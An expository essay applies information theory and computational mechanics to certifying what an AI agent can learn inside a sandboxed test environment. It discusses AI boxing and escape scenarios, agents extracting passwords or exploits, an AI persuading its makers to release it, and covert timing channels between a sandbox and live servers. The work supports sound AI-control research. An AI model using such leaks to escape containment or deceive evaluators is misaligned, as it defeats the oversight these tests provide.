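# Bounding what an agent can learn in a test environment from the environment's structure

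## The question, and the information theory it needs

Developers often test an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions) in a sandbox, a closed computing environment where its mistakes do no harm. Suppose a company puts a coding agent in a sandbox for a week. The sandbox imitates the company's office network, with a file server, a mail server and a queue of bug reports, but has no internet connection. The agent reads files, runs programs and writes to simulated colleagues, who reply. At the end of the week, the sandbox's designers want to know what the agent cannot have learned there. Can they rule out that it now knows the administrator password of the real network? Can they rule out that it found an exploit (a way to make software or hardware do what its makers meant to prevent) that also works on the company's live servers?

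The designers could examine the agent, by questioning it or looking inside it, or they could reason from the sandbox alone. If the agent saw nothing connected with the password, it cannot have learned the password during the test, however clever it is. With a proof of that, the designers would not have to trust the agent's answers. A certificate is a proof that, under stated assumptions, no agent in a given class could learn a given thing during the test. Certificates use tools from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to measure communication in bits, and from computational mechanics, a later field. The main quantities in computational mechanics, excess entropy and statistical complexity, measure how much structure a process has over time.

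To reason from the sandbox alone, the designers need an exact description of what it shows the agent. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, call this description the interface. For every sequence of actions the agent might take, the interface gives the probability of every sequence of observations that could come back. In an ordinary sandbox, the agent's past observations do not depend on its future actions. The history, H, is the sequence of actions and observations up to a given moment of the test. These definitions do not involve the agent's design or computing power, so whatever follows from the interface alone holds for both weak and superhuman agents.

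Rosas and colleagues wanted this mainly to make simulations less computationally demanding. A sandbox for a simple robot does not need the quantum dynamics of the whole planet, because the robot could never tell the difference. A designer who wants a certificate can use the same reasoning, because something that makes no difference at the interface cannot teach the agent anything.

### Three senses of "learn"

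The agent can learn to predict the sandbox. After a few days, it expects the mail server to restart at midnight and one simulated colleague to ignore the first message. This is knowledge of the test environment itself, and the designers may not mind the agent having it.

The agent can also learn an outside fact, something true of the world beyond the test environment, such as the password. This requires a path from the world into the sandbox, and there often is one. For example, someone fills the simulated file server with real configuration files and forgets to remove the secrets from one of them.

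The agent can also work out a consequence of what it has seen. Suppose the sandbox contains a public copy of a compression library because the bug reports concern it. The agent reads the code and notices that a malformed archive makes the library overwrite memory it should not touch. Nobody knew of this flaw, but the agent could deduce it from the code, and the live servers run the same code.

An agent can have one kind of knowledge without the others. It could predict a fully scripted sandbox perfectly and learn nothing new about the outside world, or it could read a password in one stray line and be no better at predicting the sandbox. A limit on prediction depends on how much pattern the environment has, while a limit on outside facts depends on how much the environment varies with the outside world. Working out a consequence of what is already known adds no bits by Shannon's measure,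 so that measure misses the way people find many exploits.

### Where the wish comes from

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers described building advanced AI inside a "leakproof" simulated world, studying it there, and then deciding whether to give it access to ours. The makers would have to stop information from leaking in as well as keep the AI from getting out, because an AI that understood them could talk them into releasing it. Chalmers did not believe they could keep all information out, since people would design the simulated world and a sufficiently able mind could infer something about them from the design. He concluded that leakproofing would fail against a superintelligence but was worth approximating in the early stages, with as little input to the AI as possible.

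A chapter summary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) describes two related proposals in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Informational containment restricts what flows into and out of the AI. Data deprivation confines the AI to a narrow subject, such as the chemistry of peptides. Bostrom had doubts about data deprivation because data that look narrow may contain circumstantial traces of other things, or bear on other fields in ways nobody has noticed. A capable enough AI might also get a long way by pure reflection. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading guide to the same chapter, condenses this to the remark that a strong AI may infer much from little apparent access to information. Traces in the data can in principle be counted in bits, but that count leaves out how far an agent gets by reflection.

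In *Information theoretic boxing of superintelligences*, Mckernon and Shovelain express this goal in bits and call it "input boxing". A given harmful action, such as a minimal escape, requires a certain amount of information about the outside world, and an agent with less than that cannot carry it out. They assume that the agent already extracts everything its data imply, so the calculation doesn't depend on how intelligent it is. They suggest using such a box during safety evaluations.

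Mckernon and Shovelain also discuss a conjecture by the researcher John Wentworth that observing N more bits lets a system do at most N more bits of optimization. Wentworth found it false, because a short password can unlock a long message. They reply that the password helps only if the agent can use it, and that the sandbox prevents this. This seems right while the agent stays in the sandbox. But tests are usually run to decide whether to deploy an agent, and one that leaves the sandbox with a password in memory can use it then. Learning a few bits can therefore lead to great harm, so designers have to ask which facts those bits concern.

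### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. Suppose an administrator picked the real password, W, from a list of eight, each equally likely. Then W has an entropy of 3 bits, and three yes-or-no questions are enough to settle it. The general formula is

Ent(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)),

where the sum runs over the possible values of X. (Textbooks write H(X); "Ent" leaves the letter H free for the history.) If the administrator has a favourite and picks it half of the time, and picks each of the other seven with probability 1/14, the entropy drops to about 2.4 bits. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the practical meaning: the best code for reporting X needs, on average, at least Ent(X) binary digits and at most one more.

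Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = Ent(X) − Ent(X|Y),

where Ent(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, has a small example that one can dress up as two servers, A and B. At least one of them is always up, and the three possible combinations are equally likely. Each server taken alone has an entropy of 0.92 bits, and the mutual information between them is 0.25 bits.

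That 0.25 bits is an average over two situations. One time in three, the agent finds A down and knows that B is up. Two times in three, it finds A up and becomes less sure about B, with its uncertainty rising from 0.92 bits to 1 bit. A small average can also include rare but serious leaks. If a sandbox reveals an entire random 64-bit key in one test out of a thousand and shows nothing about it otherwise, the mutual information between the key and the history is only 0.064 bits.

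Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|K), is the average information that Y gives about X to someone who already knows K. It can be larger than ordinary mutual information, I(X;Y). Let W be a secret bit and Y a bit that the sandbox shows, each set by its own fair coin toss. Let K be 0 if the two match and 1 if they differ. Y alone gives 0 bits of information about W, but it gives 1 bit to an agent that already knows K, because the agent can work out W from Y and K. So the designers cannot judge an observation harmless without some idea of what the agent already knew.

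The effect also occurs within a single test. Suppose the sandbox shows Y in a file on Monday and K in another on Thursday. An auditor who checks each file separately finds 0 bits about W in each and passes both, but the agent combines them. The chain rule for mutual information gives the correct total for a whole history, which is the sum of what each step adds for someone who has seen all the earlier steps.

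### Channels and processing

When the designers know how a leak works but not how probable the various secrets are, they can use channel capacity, which is the largest mutual information a channel can carry per use, taken over all possible probabilities for its input. For example, suppose the sandbox shares a disk with a live server, and a delay in reading the disk signals whether the server is busy. If the signal is wrong 11% of the time in either direction, its capacity is 1 bit minus the entropy of an 11% chance, or almost exactly half a bit per reading. A thousand readings therefore carry at most about 500 bits.

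What the agent then does with its readings falls under the data processing inequality. If Z depends on X only by way of Y, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

The proof starts from the fact that Z adds no information about X once Y is known, so the pair (Y, Z) contains exactly as much information about X as Y does. Dropping Y from the pair cannot increase that information, so Z alone contains no more than Y. For example, suppose the disk signal is busy half of the time, and the agent's readings of it are wrong 11% of the time, so each carries half a bit. If the agent copies them into a notebook that also garbles 11% of its entries, the notebook is wrong about 20% of the time and holds about 0.29 bits per entry. Processing the notebook alone cannot recover the rest. Some processing loses no information. An agent trying to tell which of two biased coins produced a series of tosses can forget the order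 and keep only the number of heads, as an exercise of Tulsiani's asks students to prove.

For the sandbox, let X be the outside fact W, let Y be the history H, and let Z be anything the agent stores, writes or concludes. If the agent started with no information about W, thinking about H cannot give it any information about W that H did not contain. This is the main reason to hope for guarantees that do not depend on the agent's intelligence. However, the theorem does not account for the computation needed to extract information. In common encryption schemes, the public key mathematically determines the private key, so an agent that has read the public key counts as having all the information in the private key, whether or not it can calculate that key.

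All these measures need a probability distribution, but a password is a single string. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints the string and then stops. It is small for a regular string, such as the first million binary digits of π, and close to the string's length for most strings. No program can compute it for every string. Grünwald and Vitányi show that for strings drawn from a simple distribution, the average Kolmogorov complexity is close to the entropy.

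### The form of the bound

The designers in the example would like to prove a statement of this form:

for every agent, I(W;H) ≤ b bits.

The bound applies to every agent, including one that opens every file and asks the most revealing questions. A very restricted sandbox shows how such a bound can hold regardless of ability. If the agent gets one yes-or-no answer a day and sees nothing else, it can learn at most 7 bits in a week. With well-chosen questions, it could identify one password out of 128, but no agent could reliably do so from a longer list.

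The statement needs two additions to mean what the designers want. First, someone has to specify what the sandbox would show for each possible value of W, because the interface as Rosas and colleagues define it does not mention W. If the sandbox would show the same things with the same probabilities whatever the password is, b is zero. Second, the bound must either cover only agents that start with no information about W or take the conditional form I(W;H|K) ≤ b, where K is what the agent already knows. An agent that arrived knowing the password could type it, and the history would then contain the password although the sandbox had taught the agent nothing.

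The designers can work out how small b has to be from Fano's inequality, which Tulsiani proves in the same notes. It gives a minimum rate of wrong guesses for a given amount of remaining uncertainty. Suppose the password is one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities, which is 10 bits of entropy, and the designers have proved that b is 1 bit. Nine bits of uncertainty remain, and the inequality implies that the agent's best guess is wrong at least 83% of the time. Before the test, its chance of guessing right was about one in a thousand, and one bit of the right kind of information can raise that to about one in six. To be sure of keeping the chance below one in a hundred, the designers would have to prove a bound of about 0.02 bits for the entire week.

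## Measuring the structure in what an environment shows

The simplest environment to analyse is one that the agent only watches. Suppose the designers let the agent read the status log of a simulated server, and the server adds a 1 or a 0 to the log every minute whatever the agent does. The agent studies the log and gets better at predicting it. The log's probabilities limit how much the agent can improve, and the designers can calculate that limit from them without knowing anything about the agent. Environments that respond to the agent's actions need an extension of these ideas.

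### Randomness and pattern

We assume that the log is stationary, meaning that a pattern such as 0110 is as probable on Friday as on Monday. The entropy of a block of L consecutive symbols is usually written H(L), while H alone still means the history. For a fair coin, H(L) is L bits. For a log that repeats 10000 forever, H(L) rises to log₂ 5, about 2.32 bits, and stays there, because the only uncertainty is where in the cycle the block begins.

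Most logs mix the two kinds of behaviour. To separate them, look at how much each extra symbol adds:

h(L) = H(L) − H(L−1).

h(L) is the uncertainty about the next symbol for an agent that has seen the L−1 symbols before it. More context cannot increase that uncertainty on average, so h(L) never rises as L grows. It also cannot fall below zero, so it converges to a limit, the entropy rate h, which is the uncertainty in bits that remains about each new observation once the whole past is known.

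An agent with little context finds the log more random than it really is, by h(L) − h bits at length L. Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, add up these overestimates and get the excess entropy:

E = [h(1) − h] + [h(2) − h] + [h(3) − h] + …

The first L terms of this sum come to H(L) − hL, since all the intermediate entropies cancel. So for long blocks

H(L) ≈ E + hL.

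The entropy curve approaches a straight line with slope h, and E is the height at which that line meets the vertical axis. A fair coin has h = 1 and E = 0. Any log that repeats with period p has h = 0 and E = log₂ p. E is infinite for some processes, such as the Thue–Morse sequence, which you get by starting from 1 and repeatedly replacing every 1 with 10 and every 0 with 01. The sequence contains no randomness, but the excess entropy computed from blocks of it grows with the logarithm of the block length.

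Excess entropy is also the mutual information between the past and the future. To see this, cut the log at the present moment and take L symbols on each side. Mutual information also equals the sum of the two separate entropies minus the joint entropy. Here that is H(L) + H(L) − H(2L), which for large L becomes

(E + hL) + (E + hL) − (E + 2hL) = E.

The data processing inequality gives the designers their first bound: whatever the agent keeps from the log, in its notes or anywhere else, holds at most E bits of information about everything the log will show later. The bound applies however intelligent the agent is, as long as it has no other source of information about the server. Crutchfield and Feldman also call E the "cost of amnesia". If the developers wipe the agent's memory in the middle of the week, the log will look more random to it by a total of E bits while it catches up.

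### The smallest exact predictor

An agent could predict the log as well as anyone can by memorising all of it, but most of that memory would be wasted. For the log that repeats 10000, the agent only needs to remember its place in the cycle. Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield, in *Computational Mechanics* (2001), work out what an exact predictor has to remember in general. The construction goes like this:

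1. Take every possible past of the log, and for each one write down the probabilities it gives to every possible future.
2. Put two pasts in the same class if those probabilities are identical. Each class is a causal state.
3. For each causal state and each symbol that can come next, record the probability of the symbol and the causal state it leads to.

The states and the transitions between them make up the ε-machine. The third step works because two pasts that give the same predictions will still give the same predictions after the same symbol follows both. So an agent that knows the current causal state and sees the next symbol also knows the next causal state, and can discard the rest of the log.

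The statistical complexity, C, is the entropy of the causal states. It is the least memory, on average, that an exact predictor built from the past must keep. A predictor can use more, for example by remembering details that don't affect its predictions.

Excess entropy is never larger than statistical complexity. The past bears on the future only through the causal state, so the mutual information between past and future equals the mutual information between the state and the future:

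E = C − Ent(state | future).

The last term is the uncertainty about the present state that would remain after seeing the entire future. This term, called the crypticity, equals C − E and cannot be negative, so E ≤ C. According to *Time's Barbed Arrow* (2009), a process must store at least C bits to communicate E bits from its past to its future. *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation* (2010) describes the crypticity as, roughly, an irreducible overhead.

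Chang, Berk and Gu (2026) prove a quantum version of this bound in *How much randomness in a quantum process can be explained using memory?*. They show that a quantum memory needs an entropy of at least E/2. The factor of two arises because, with entanglement, one quantum bit can carry up to two bits of mutual information.

### Two logs with the same states

Two standard examples show how far apart E and C can be. The first is a log of routine checks on a server, with a 1 for each check the server answers and a 0 for each one it misses. After an answered check, the server is equally likely to answer or miss the next one. After a missed check, a watchdog program restarts the server, so it always answers the next one. The log is random except that it never contains two 0s in a row. This is the Golden Mean process, named after the golden ratio, which sets how fast the number of permitted sequences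 grows with length.

We find the causal states by comparing pasts. After a 1, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and after a 0 it is always 1. Earlier symbols make no difference, so there are two causal states, which we can call "free" (after a 1) and "forced" (after a 0).

In the second log, a 1 means the server is busy and a 0 means it is idle. Every job takes exactly two minutes, and whenever no job is running, a new one starts with probability one half. The 1s therefore come in runs of even length, so this is called the Even process. If the number of 1s since the last 0 is even, no job is running, and the next symbol is a fair coin toss. If the number is odd, the server is halfway through a job and the next symbol must be 1. Again there are two lasting states, free and forced.

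The two ε-machines differ only in the symbols their transitions produce. From the free state, each machine is equally likely to stay there or move to the forced state. From the forced state, it always returns to the free state and produces a 1. In the Golden Mean process, staying in the free state produces a 1 and moving to the forced state produces a 0. In the Even process, these two symbols are swapped.

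Both processes spend 2/3 of the time free and 1/3 forced, so they have the same h and C. A free state gives one bit of unpredictability and a forced state gives none, so h = 2/3 bit per symbol. C is the entropy of the split between free and forced states, which is 0.918 bits.

The excess entropies are very different. The Golden Mean process is Markov of order 1, meaning that the last symbol is all an agent needs for prediction. Crutchfield and Feldman show that for any process of order R,

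E = H(R) − Rh.

One symbol in three is a 0, so H(1) = 0.918 and E = 0.918 − 0.667 = 0.252 bits. This is the same value as for the two servers of which at least one is always up, because two neighbouring symbols can also be 01, 10 or 11, each with probability 1/3.

The Even process has no finite order, because an agent that has seen only 1s, however many, cannot be sure whether a job is halfway through. But the future of the log determines the present state, which is free if the number of 1s from now until the next 0 is even and forced if it is odd. The crypticity is therefore zero, and E = C = 0.918 bits.

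The same result comes from adding up the overestimates:

| Quantity (bits) | Golden Mean | Even |
|---|---|---|
| h(1) | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| h(2) | 0.667 | 0.874 |
| h(3) | 0.667 | 0.792 |
| h(4) | 0.667 | 0.770 |
| h (limit) | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| E | 0.252 | 0.918 |

For the Golden Mean process, E consists of a single overestimate. For the Even process, the overestimates halve every two steps, so E is twice the sum of the first two, or 2 × (0.252 + 0.207) = 0.918.

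These figures differ from published ones in two places. Crutchfield and Feldman list 0.902 for the Even process, but they estimated it from blocks of finite length, and such estimates are too low. *Agentic Information Theory* (Crutchfield and Jurgens, 2025) gives 0.918 as the excess entropy of both the Even and Golden Mean processes, but that value is correct only for the Even process.

### What crypticity hides

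The crypticity of the Golden Mean process is 0.918 − 0.252 = 0.667 bits. This is the average uncertainty about the server's starting state that remains for someone who reads the log from that point on. If the first symbol is 0, the server started in the free state. If it is 1, which happens two-thirds of the time, both starting states are equally likely. Later symbols don't help, because after a 1 the server is in the free state either way. So one bit of uncertainty remains two-thirds of the time, which averages to 0.667 bits.

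*Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present* (2009) says that a process "hides" this many bits, and that when crypticity is high, observers can learn little or nothing about the hidden organisation from measurements. High crypticity does not guarantee secrecy in a sandbox, however, because the causal state is by definition a function of the past. An agent that has the right model of the Golden Mean process and has been watching all along knows its state exactly after a single symbol. The 0.667 bits are hidden from someone who sees only the later symbols.

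The designers could make a similar mistake with a small excess entropy. *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (2009) notes that excess entropy is a widely used diagnostic for complex systems, but warns that it does not measure the information stored inside them. Crutchfield and Feldman give an extreme example, the simple nondeterministic source, which has three hidden states and an excess entropy of only about 0.147 bits. A 1 reveals the hidden state, but each 0 after that leaves the observer unsure which of two states the source is in. Right after a 1, the chance of another 1 is zero. After one 0 it is 1/4, after two it is 1/3, after three it is 3/8, and so on towards 1/2. Each count of 0s since the last 1 gives a different prediction, so there are infinitely many causal states. An agent gains very little predictive information from this log, but it would have to keep a count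 with no upper limit to predict the log exactly.

### Finding out which state the environment is in

So far we have assumed that the agent has been watching forever. An agent that has just arrived in the sandbox may know how the server works but not what state the server is in. Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Synchronizing to the Environment*, study how such an agent learns the state. They call the agent synchronized once it knows the state with certainty. From then on, its average uncertainty about each new symbol is exactly h.

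They define the synchronization information, S, by taking the agent's average uncertainty about the state before it has seen anything, adding its uncertainty after one symbol, then after two, and so on. They also define the transient information, T, from the entropy curve alone. It is the total gap between the curve and the straight line that the curve approaches:

T = Σ [E + hL − H(L)],

where the sum starts at L = 0. For an environment that is Markov of order R and whose states the agent observes directly, they prove that

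S = T + R(R+1)h/2.

The proof is short. In such an environment, the state is a block of R symbols. An agent that has seen the first L symbols of the block still has H(R) − H(L) bits of uncertainty about the whole block, and it has none once it has seen all R. So S is the sum of H(R) − H(L) for L from 0 to R−1. At length R the entropy curve has already reached its line, so H(R) = E + hR, and each term can be split in two:

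H(R) − H(L) = [E + hL − H(L)] + h(R − L).

The first parts add up to T, because the gap is zero from length R onwards. The second parts add up to h(R + (R−1) + … + 1), which is hR(R+1)/2.

In the Golden Mean process, R = 1. The entropy curve is below its line only at L = 0, where the gap is E, so T = 0.252. The theorem gives S = 0.252 + 0.667 = 0.918 bits. Calculating S directly gives the same value, because the agent starts out unsure between two states with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, which is 0.918 bits of uncertainty, and knows the state after the first symbol.

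The theorem does not cover the Even process, which has no finite order, but adding up the uncertainties directly gives about 3.17. T has the same value here, and Crutchfield and Feldman's finite-length estimate of it is 3.03. The agent stays unsure until it sees its first 0, which takes 3.3 symbols on average. The full ε-machine has two extra states for this waiting period, one for an even and one for an odd number of 1s seen so far. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) calls such states transient, because the machine leaves them and does not return, and says they reflect the computational effort of synchronizing.

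Logs with equal excess entropy can differ in how quickly an agent works out its position in the pattern. There are essentially three different binary logs with period 5, and all have E = 2.32 bits. If the log repeats 11000, the agent needs 2.4 symbols on average to do this, and S is 4.07. If it repeats 10000, the agent needs 2.8 symbols and S is 5.27. If it repeats 10101, the agent needs 3.2 symbols and S is 4.87.

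S measures how uncertain the agent is about its place in the cycle and how long that uncertainty lasts. It adds up the uncertainty at every step, counting the same uncertainty again for as long as it lasts, so its unit is bits multiplied by symbols. In the 11000 log, S is 4.07, but the agent can learn at most 2.32 bits about its place in the cycle, because that is the entropy of its place. Designers should therefore be careful with Crutchfield and Feldman's description of S as the average total information that the agent must extract in order to synchronize.

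The assumptions matter more for a certificate. The theorem is about an agent that already has a correct model of the environment and only watches. A coding agent in its first hour in a sandbox has no such model and has to discover, for example, that jobs take two minutes or that a watchdog exists. S leaves out all of that discovery, as well as the errors an agent makes when it estimates probabilities from limited data.

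### Surprise and meaning, one symbol at a time

Entropy rate and statistical complexity are long-run averages. Crutchfield and Jurgens instead follow an agent from one symbol to the next and assign two numbers to each observation. The surprise is log₂(1/p), where p is the symbol's probability under the agent's model. The "degree of meaning" is log₂(1/q), where q is the long-run probability of the causal state that the symbol leads to. Their agent also has a fixed model and takes no actions, and they leave relaxing these assumptions to later papers.

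For an agent watching the Golden Mean log from the free state, a 0 and a 1 are equally surprising, at 1 bit each. The 0's degree of meaning is 1.585 bits because it leads to the rarer, forced state, and the 1's is 0.585 bits. The 1 that must follow a 0 has no surprise, but its degree of meaning is also 0.585 bits because the agent learns from it that the server is free again. Over a long log, the average surprise is h and the average degree of meaning is C. Crutchfield and Jurgens also prove that if the log is stationary and ergodic (so that one long run has the same averages as many separate runs), then so are the series of surprises and degrees of meaning. An auditor could therefore estimate both averages from a single long log.

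As in the two-server example, the information that past symbols give about a new one can be negative or positive. In the Golden Mean log, a 1 has probability 2/3 overall but only 1/2 after another 1, so in the pair 11 the first symbol gives −0.415 bits about the second. In the pairs 10 and 01 it gives +0.585 bits. The three pairs are equally common, so the average is 0.252 bits, which is again the excess entropy.

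Crutchfield and Jurgens also divide the new information in each symbol into a part that affects the process's future and a part that does not. If the designers black out a line of the log, the second part is what an agent cannot reconstruct from the other lines. In the Golden Mean log, this is 0.459 of the symbol's 0.918 bits of uncertainty. In the Even log, it is zero, because the 1s before and after the gap have to form runs of even length and only one symbol makes that work. Redacting single lines of the Even log would therefore hide nothing from an agent that knew how the server behaved.

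An agent with the wrong model gets different numbers from the same log. For example, an agent might read the Even log with a Golden Mean model. One in six neighbouring pairs in the log is 00, which has zero probability under that model. Crutchfield and Jurgens assign such a pair infinite surprise and zero meaning, and their agent restarts from its starting state. An agent that could revise its model would instead learn that the model was wrong.

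"Meaning" here refers only to prediction of the log itself. A series of independent coin tosses has one causal state, so every symbol's degree of meaning is zero, as are E and C. Suppose the log mistakenly relays a random encryption key from the company's live network, one bit a minute. To an agent that knows nothing else about the key, those bits are indistinguishable from coin tosses, so all three measures are zero even though the agent can copy down the key.

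## Environments that respond to the agent's actions

The status log did not depend on what the agent did. A real coding agent restarts servers, opens files and sends messages, and these actions affect what it sees next. To describe such an environment, the designers need a separate set of probabilities for the future for every course of action the agent might take, and the interface supplies these sets. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) extended causal states to processes with inputs, and Rosas and colleagues applied the extension to sandboxes.

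Rosas and colleagues illustrate the theory with a robot that handles a deck of cards. A deck of two red and two black cards is small enough to work through completely. At each step, the robot either moves the top card to the bottom or shuffles the deck, and then sees the colour of the new top card but not its number or suit.

### World models and transducers

Rosas and colleagues define a world model as a mechanism that could lie behind the interface. It has a hidden state that changes over time and meets two conditions. First, the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next observation, so knowing more about the past would not change them. Second, future actions do not affect past states. If the next state depends only on the current state, action and observation, the world model is a transducer, and a designer can run it one step at a time.

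The term "world model" has other meanings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists learned simulators, video generators and predictive models of dynamics among them. In most of this literature, the agent plans with its own world model, but here the designers use one to produce what the agent sees.

For the small deck, the order of the cards is a world model with 4! = 24 states. Every interface has a transducer, because the entire history can always serve as the state. But the history grows without limit, so designers will want a smaller transducer.

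### Merging equivalent states

The standard way to shrink a world model is bisimulation, which merges states that behave alike. Two states are equivalent if, for every action, they have the same probability of leading to each combination of next observation and class of next state. The robot cannot tell hearts from diamonds, so two orders of the deck are equivalent if their colours are in the same order. This reduces the original 24 states to six, each standing for four of them. Written from top to bottom, the six are RRBB, RBRB, RBBR, BRRB, BRBR and BBRR.

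The definition needs to compare combinations of the next observation and the next class. Comparing the two separately would merge the Golden Mean process with the Even process, which differ only in which symbol goes with which move. The version that Rosas and colleagues print compares them separately, although their proof uses the stricter condition.

Bisimulation does not always find the smallest model. Suppose one state's predictions are an even mixture of the predictions of two others. No two of the three states are equivalent, but a designer could still delete the first and jump to one of the other two at random instead. Rosas and colleagues detect such redundancy by counting how many states have linearly independent predictions. If all the states' predictions are linearly independent, as they are for the six colour orders, no transducer with fewer states can produce the same interface.

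For some interfaces, no ordinary transducer passes this test, and the smallest representation needs negative "probabilities" for its hidden states. This representation still gives the right probability for every sequence of observations, but nobody can simulate its hidden states or easily interpret them.

### Beliefs as states

The six-state model contains information that the robot lacks. Right after a shuffle, its state already fixes the order of all four cards. To find out what the robot could know, we replace the state with a belief, which is a probability for each state given the history so far. Bayes' rule updates the belief after each action a and observation o:

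new belief in s′ = (1/Z) Σ p(o, s′ | a, s) × old belief in s,

where the sum runs over the old states s, and Z is the probability that the old belief gave to the observation.

Suppose the robot shuffles and sees red. The order is then RRBB, RBRB or RBBR, each with probability 1/3. The robot moves the top card to the bottom and sees black. That rules out RRBB, which would have shown red. The other two orders have become BRBR and BBRR, each with probability 1/2.

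The robot can reach ten different beliefs once it has seen a card, four with some uncertainty and six with none. After one card, it has one of two beliefs, depending on the colour. After two cards of different colours, two orders remain possible, and which two depends on the colour that came first. Two cards of the same colour settle the order, and so do any three cards.

Rosas and colleagues prove that beliefs can serve as the states of a transducer for the same interface if the first belief matches the actual starting probabilities. An agent can calculate these beliefs as it goes along, unlike the actual order of the cards.

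As with the simple nondeterministic source, the number of beliefs can be infinite. Barnett and Crutchfield describe a channel with two hidden states and infinitely many causal states. Computing its statistical complexity from the two hidden states would give 1 bit, but exact prediction requires 2.71 bits of memory on average.

### The ε-transducer

Designers can build the ε-transducer from the interface, without a world model. They build it like the ε-machine, except that two histories belong to the same causal state only if all future observations have the same probabilities after both, under every possible sequence of future actions. Each transition then depends on the action as well as the observation.

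Researchers in reinforcement learning (training agents by reward) call the same construction predictive state representations. The comparison of histories takes the future actions as given, regardless of how likely the agent is to choose them, so the causal states describe only the environment. An ordinary ε-machine built from a joint record of actions and observations would mix the environment's patterns with the habits of one particular agent.

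The small deck has ten causal states, one for each belief. In other cases, several beliefs share a causal state. Suppose the sandbox displays a random number once and never uses it again, and the designers' world model keeps a record of it. Agents that saw different numbers have different beliefs about that record but make the same predictions, so the ε-transducer merges those beliefs into one causal state.

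The history has to include both the agent's actions and its observations. Barnett and Crutchfield describe a channel that alternates between repeating its input bit and flipping it. If the inputs are coin tosses, the outputs look like coin tosses too, and whether the channel will repeat or flip next can't be predicted from either record alone, only from the last input and last output together. An auditor who logs only what the sandbox displayed could therefore miss something the agent could work out.

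### Why every exact predictor leads to the same model

A world model is predictive if, once you know the history and the future actions, learning the model's state does not improve your predictions of what the agent will observe. The robot's beliefs are predictive in this sense, but the actual order of the cards is not. Rosas and colleagues prove (Theorem 3) that merging all the equivalent states of any predictive world model produces the ε-transducer.

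The idea of the proof is to take a history h and any state r that the model could be in after h. The state of a transducer contains everything from the past that the model uses, so adding h to r changes no predictions. The model is also predictive, so adding r to h changes none either. Therefore

predictions from r = predictions from r and h together = predictions from h.

If r can also follow a second history, its predictions must match that history's too, so both histories have the same predictions and belong to the same causal state. Each state r therefore corresponds to exactly one causal state. Merging the states with the same predictions leaves one state per causal state, and the result is the ε-transducer.

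Barnett and Crutchfield had already proved this for models whose states are classes of histories. If a predictor lumps together histories that call for different predictions, its forecast averages those predictions, which leaves more uncertainty, measured as entropy, than separate forecasts would. An exact predictor leaves no such extra uncertainty, so it never lumps those histories together.

The six-state model of the deck shows why the theorem needs its condition. The ε-transducer has ten states, so merging the model's six states cannot produce it. The model can be smaller because its states can depend on the order of the cards before the robot has seen that order.

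Rosas and colleagues conclude that the ε-transducer "establishes what is learnable" about an environment through a given interface. The theorem supports this only for information in the history that helps predict later observations through the same interface. No agent, however intelligent, can exceed the limit on this information by studying the history. The theorem does not cover the random number that the sandbox displays once, or anything the agent knew when it arrived.

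The theorem also assumes perfect reconstruction, meaning that the world model reproduces every probability in the interface exactly. Rosas and colleagues leave approximate models to future work.

### Checking the card example

In their version of the card example, Rosas and colleagues write that the robot needs only the numbers of red and black cards it has seen since the last shuffle. They estimate that this reduces the number of states from 13! to roughly 13², or 169. But the counts are not enough, because the robot puts each card at the bottom of the deck after looking at it, so the cards come round again in the same order. The counts would be enough if the robot threw each card away instead.

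With four cards, the histories red–black and black–red have the same counts. If the robot keeps moving cards without shuffling, the fifth card will be red after the first history and black after the second. The counts after four cards are always two and two, so a predictor that kept only the counts would give red a probability of one half, even though a robot that remembered the order would be certain of the next colour.

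The gap is enormous for a full deck with 26 red and 26 black cards. There are about 5 × 10¹⁴ possible colour orders, and after one pass through the deck the robot can know which one it has. The ε-transducer therefore has at least that many causal states. The colour order has an entropy of 48.8 bits, and the counts after a full pass contain none of it. (The figure of 6 × 10¹⁰ that the paper gives for 13! is also a slip. The correct value is about 6.2 × 10⁹, and a full deck has 52!, or about 8 × 10⁶⁷, orders.)

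This doesn't affect Theorem 3, but a designer who trusted the counts would conclude that the robot had learned nothing about the order when it had actually learned all of it. When a designer simplifies a world model too far, the bound comes out too low, which is dangerous because a certificate based on that bound would understate what the agent can learn.

### Why actions matter to a bound

An agent that experiments can learn more than one that only watches. Suppose one of eight ports on a simulated server accepts connections, each with equal probability, so the designers' choice of port has an entropy of 3 bits. The sandbox also has a tool that reports whether the open port lies in a given range. An agent that neither tries a port nor uses the tool learns nothing about the choice. An agent that tries three ports one at a time learns 1.55 bits on average. An agent that uses the tool to halve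 the possibilities at each step learns all 3 bits in three steps. All three agents have the same interface, so the designers have to calculate the bound for the most informative way of acting.

Designers also have to allow for agents that react to what they see. Suppose a sandbox has 1,024 folders, one of which contains a random 20-bit code, and a note on the desktop identifies the right folder. An agent that follows a fixed script can read the note, but it then opens a folder chosen in advance, which is the right one in one test out of 1,024. On average, it learns about 0.02 bits of the code. An agent that reads the note and acts on it learns all 20 bits. Trying out many fixed scripts would therefore badly mislead the designers about what the sandbox reveals.

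Statistical complexity also depends on the agent's actions. Barnett and Crutchfield analyse a channel that outputs a 1 only if the current input and the previous one are both 0. A status page would behave the same way if it showed "idle" only when the agent had sent no request in this minute or the last. An agent that sends a request every minute always sees "busy", so it cannot distinguish this page from one that is stuck on "busy". The environment then stays in one causal state, and its statistical complexity is 0 bits. If the agent tosses a coin each minute to decide whether to send a request, the two causal states are equally common and the complexity is 1 bit. Barnett and Crutchfield remove this dependence by taking the highest value over all possible inputs, just as channel capacity is the highest mutual information.

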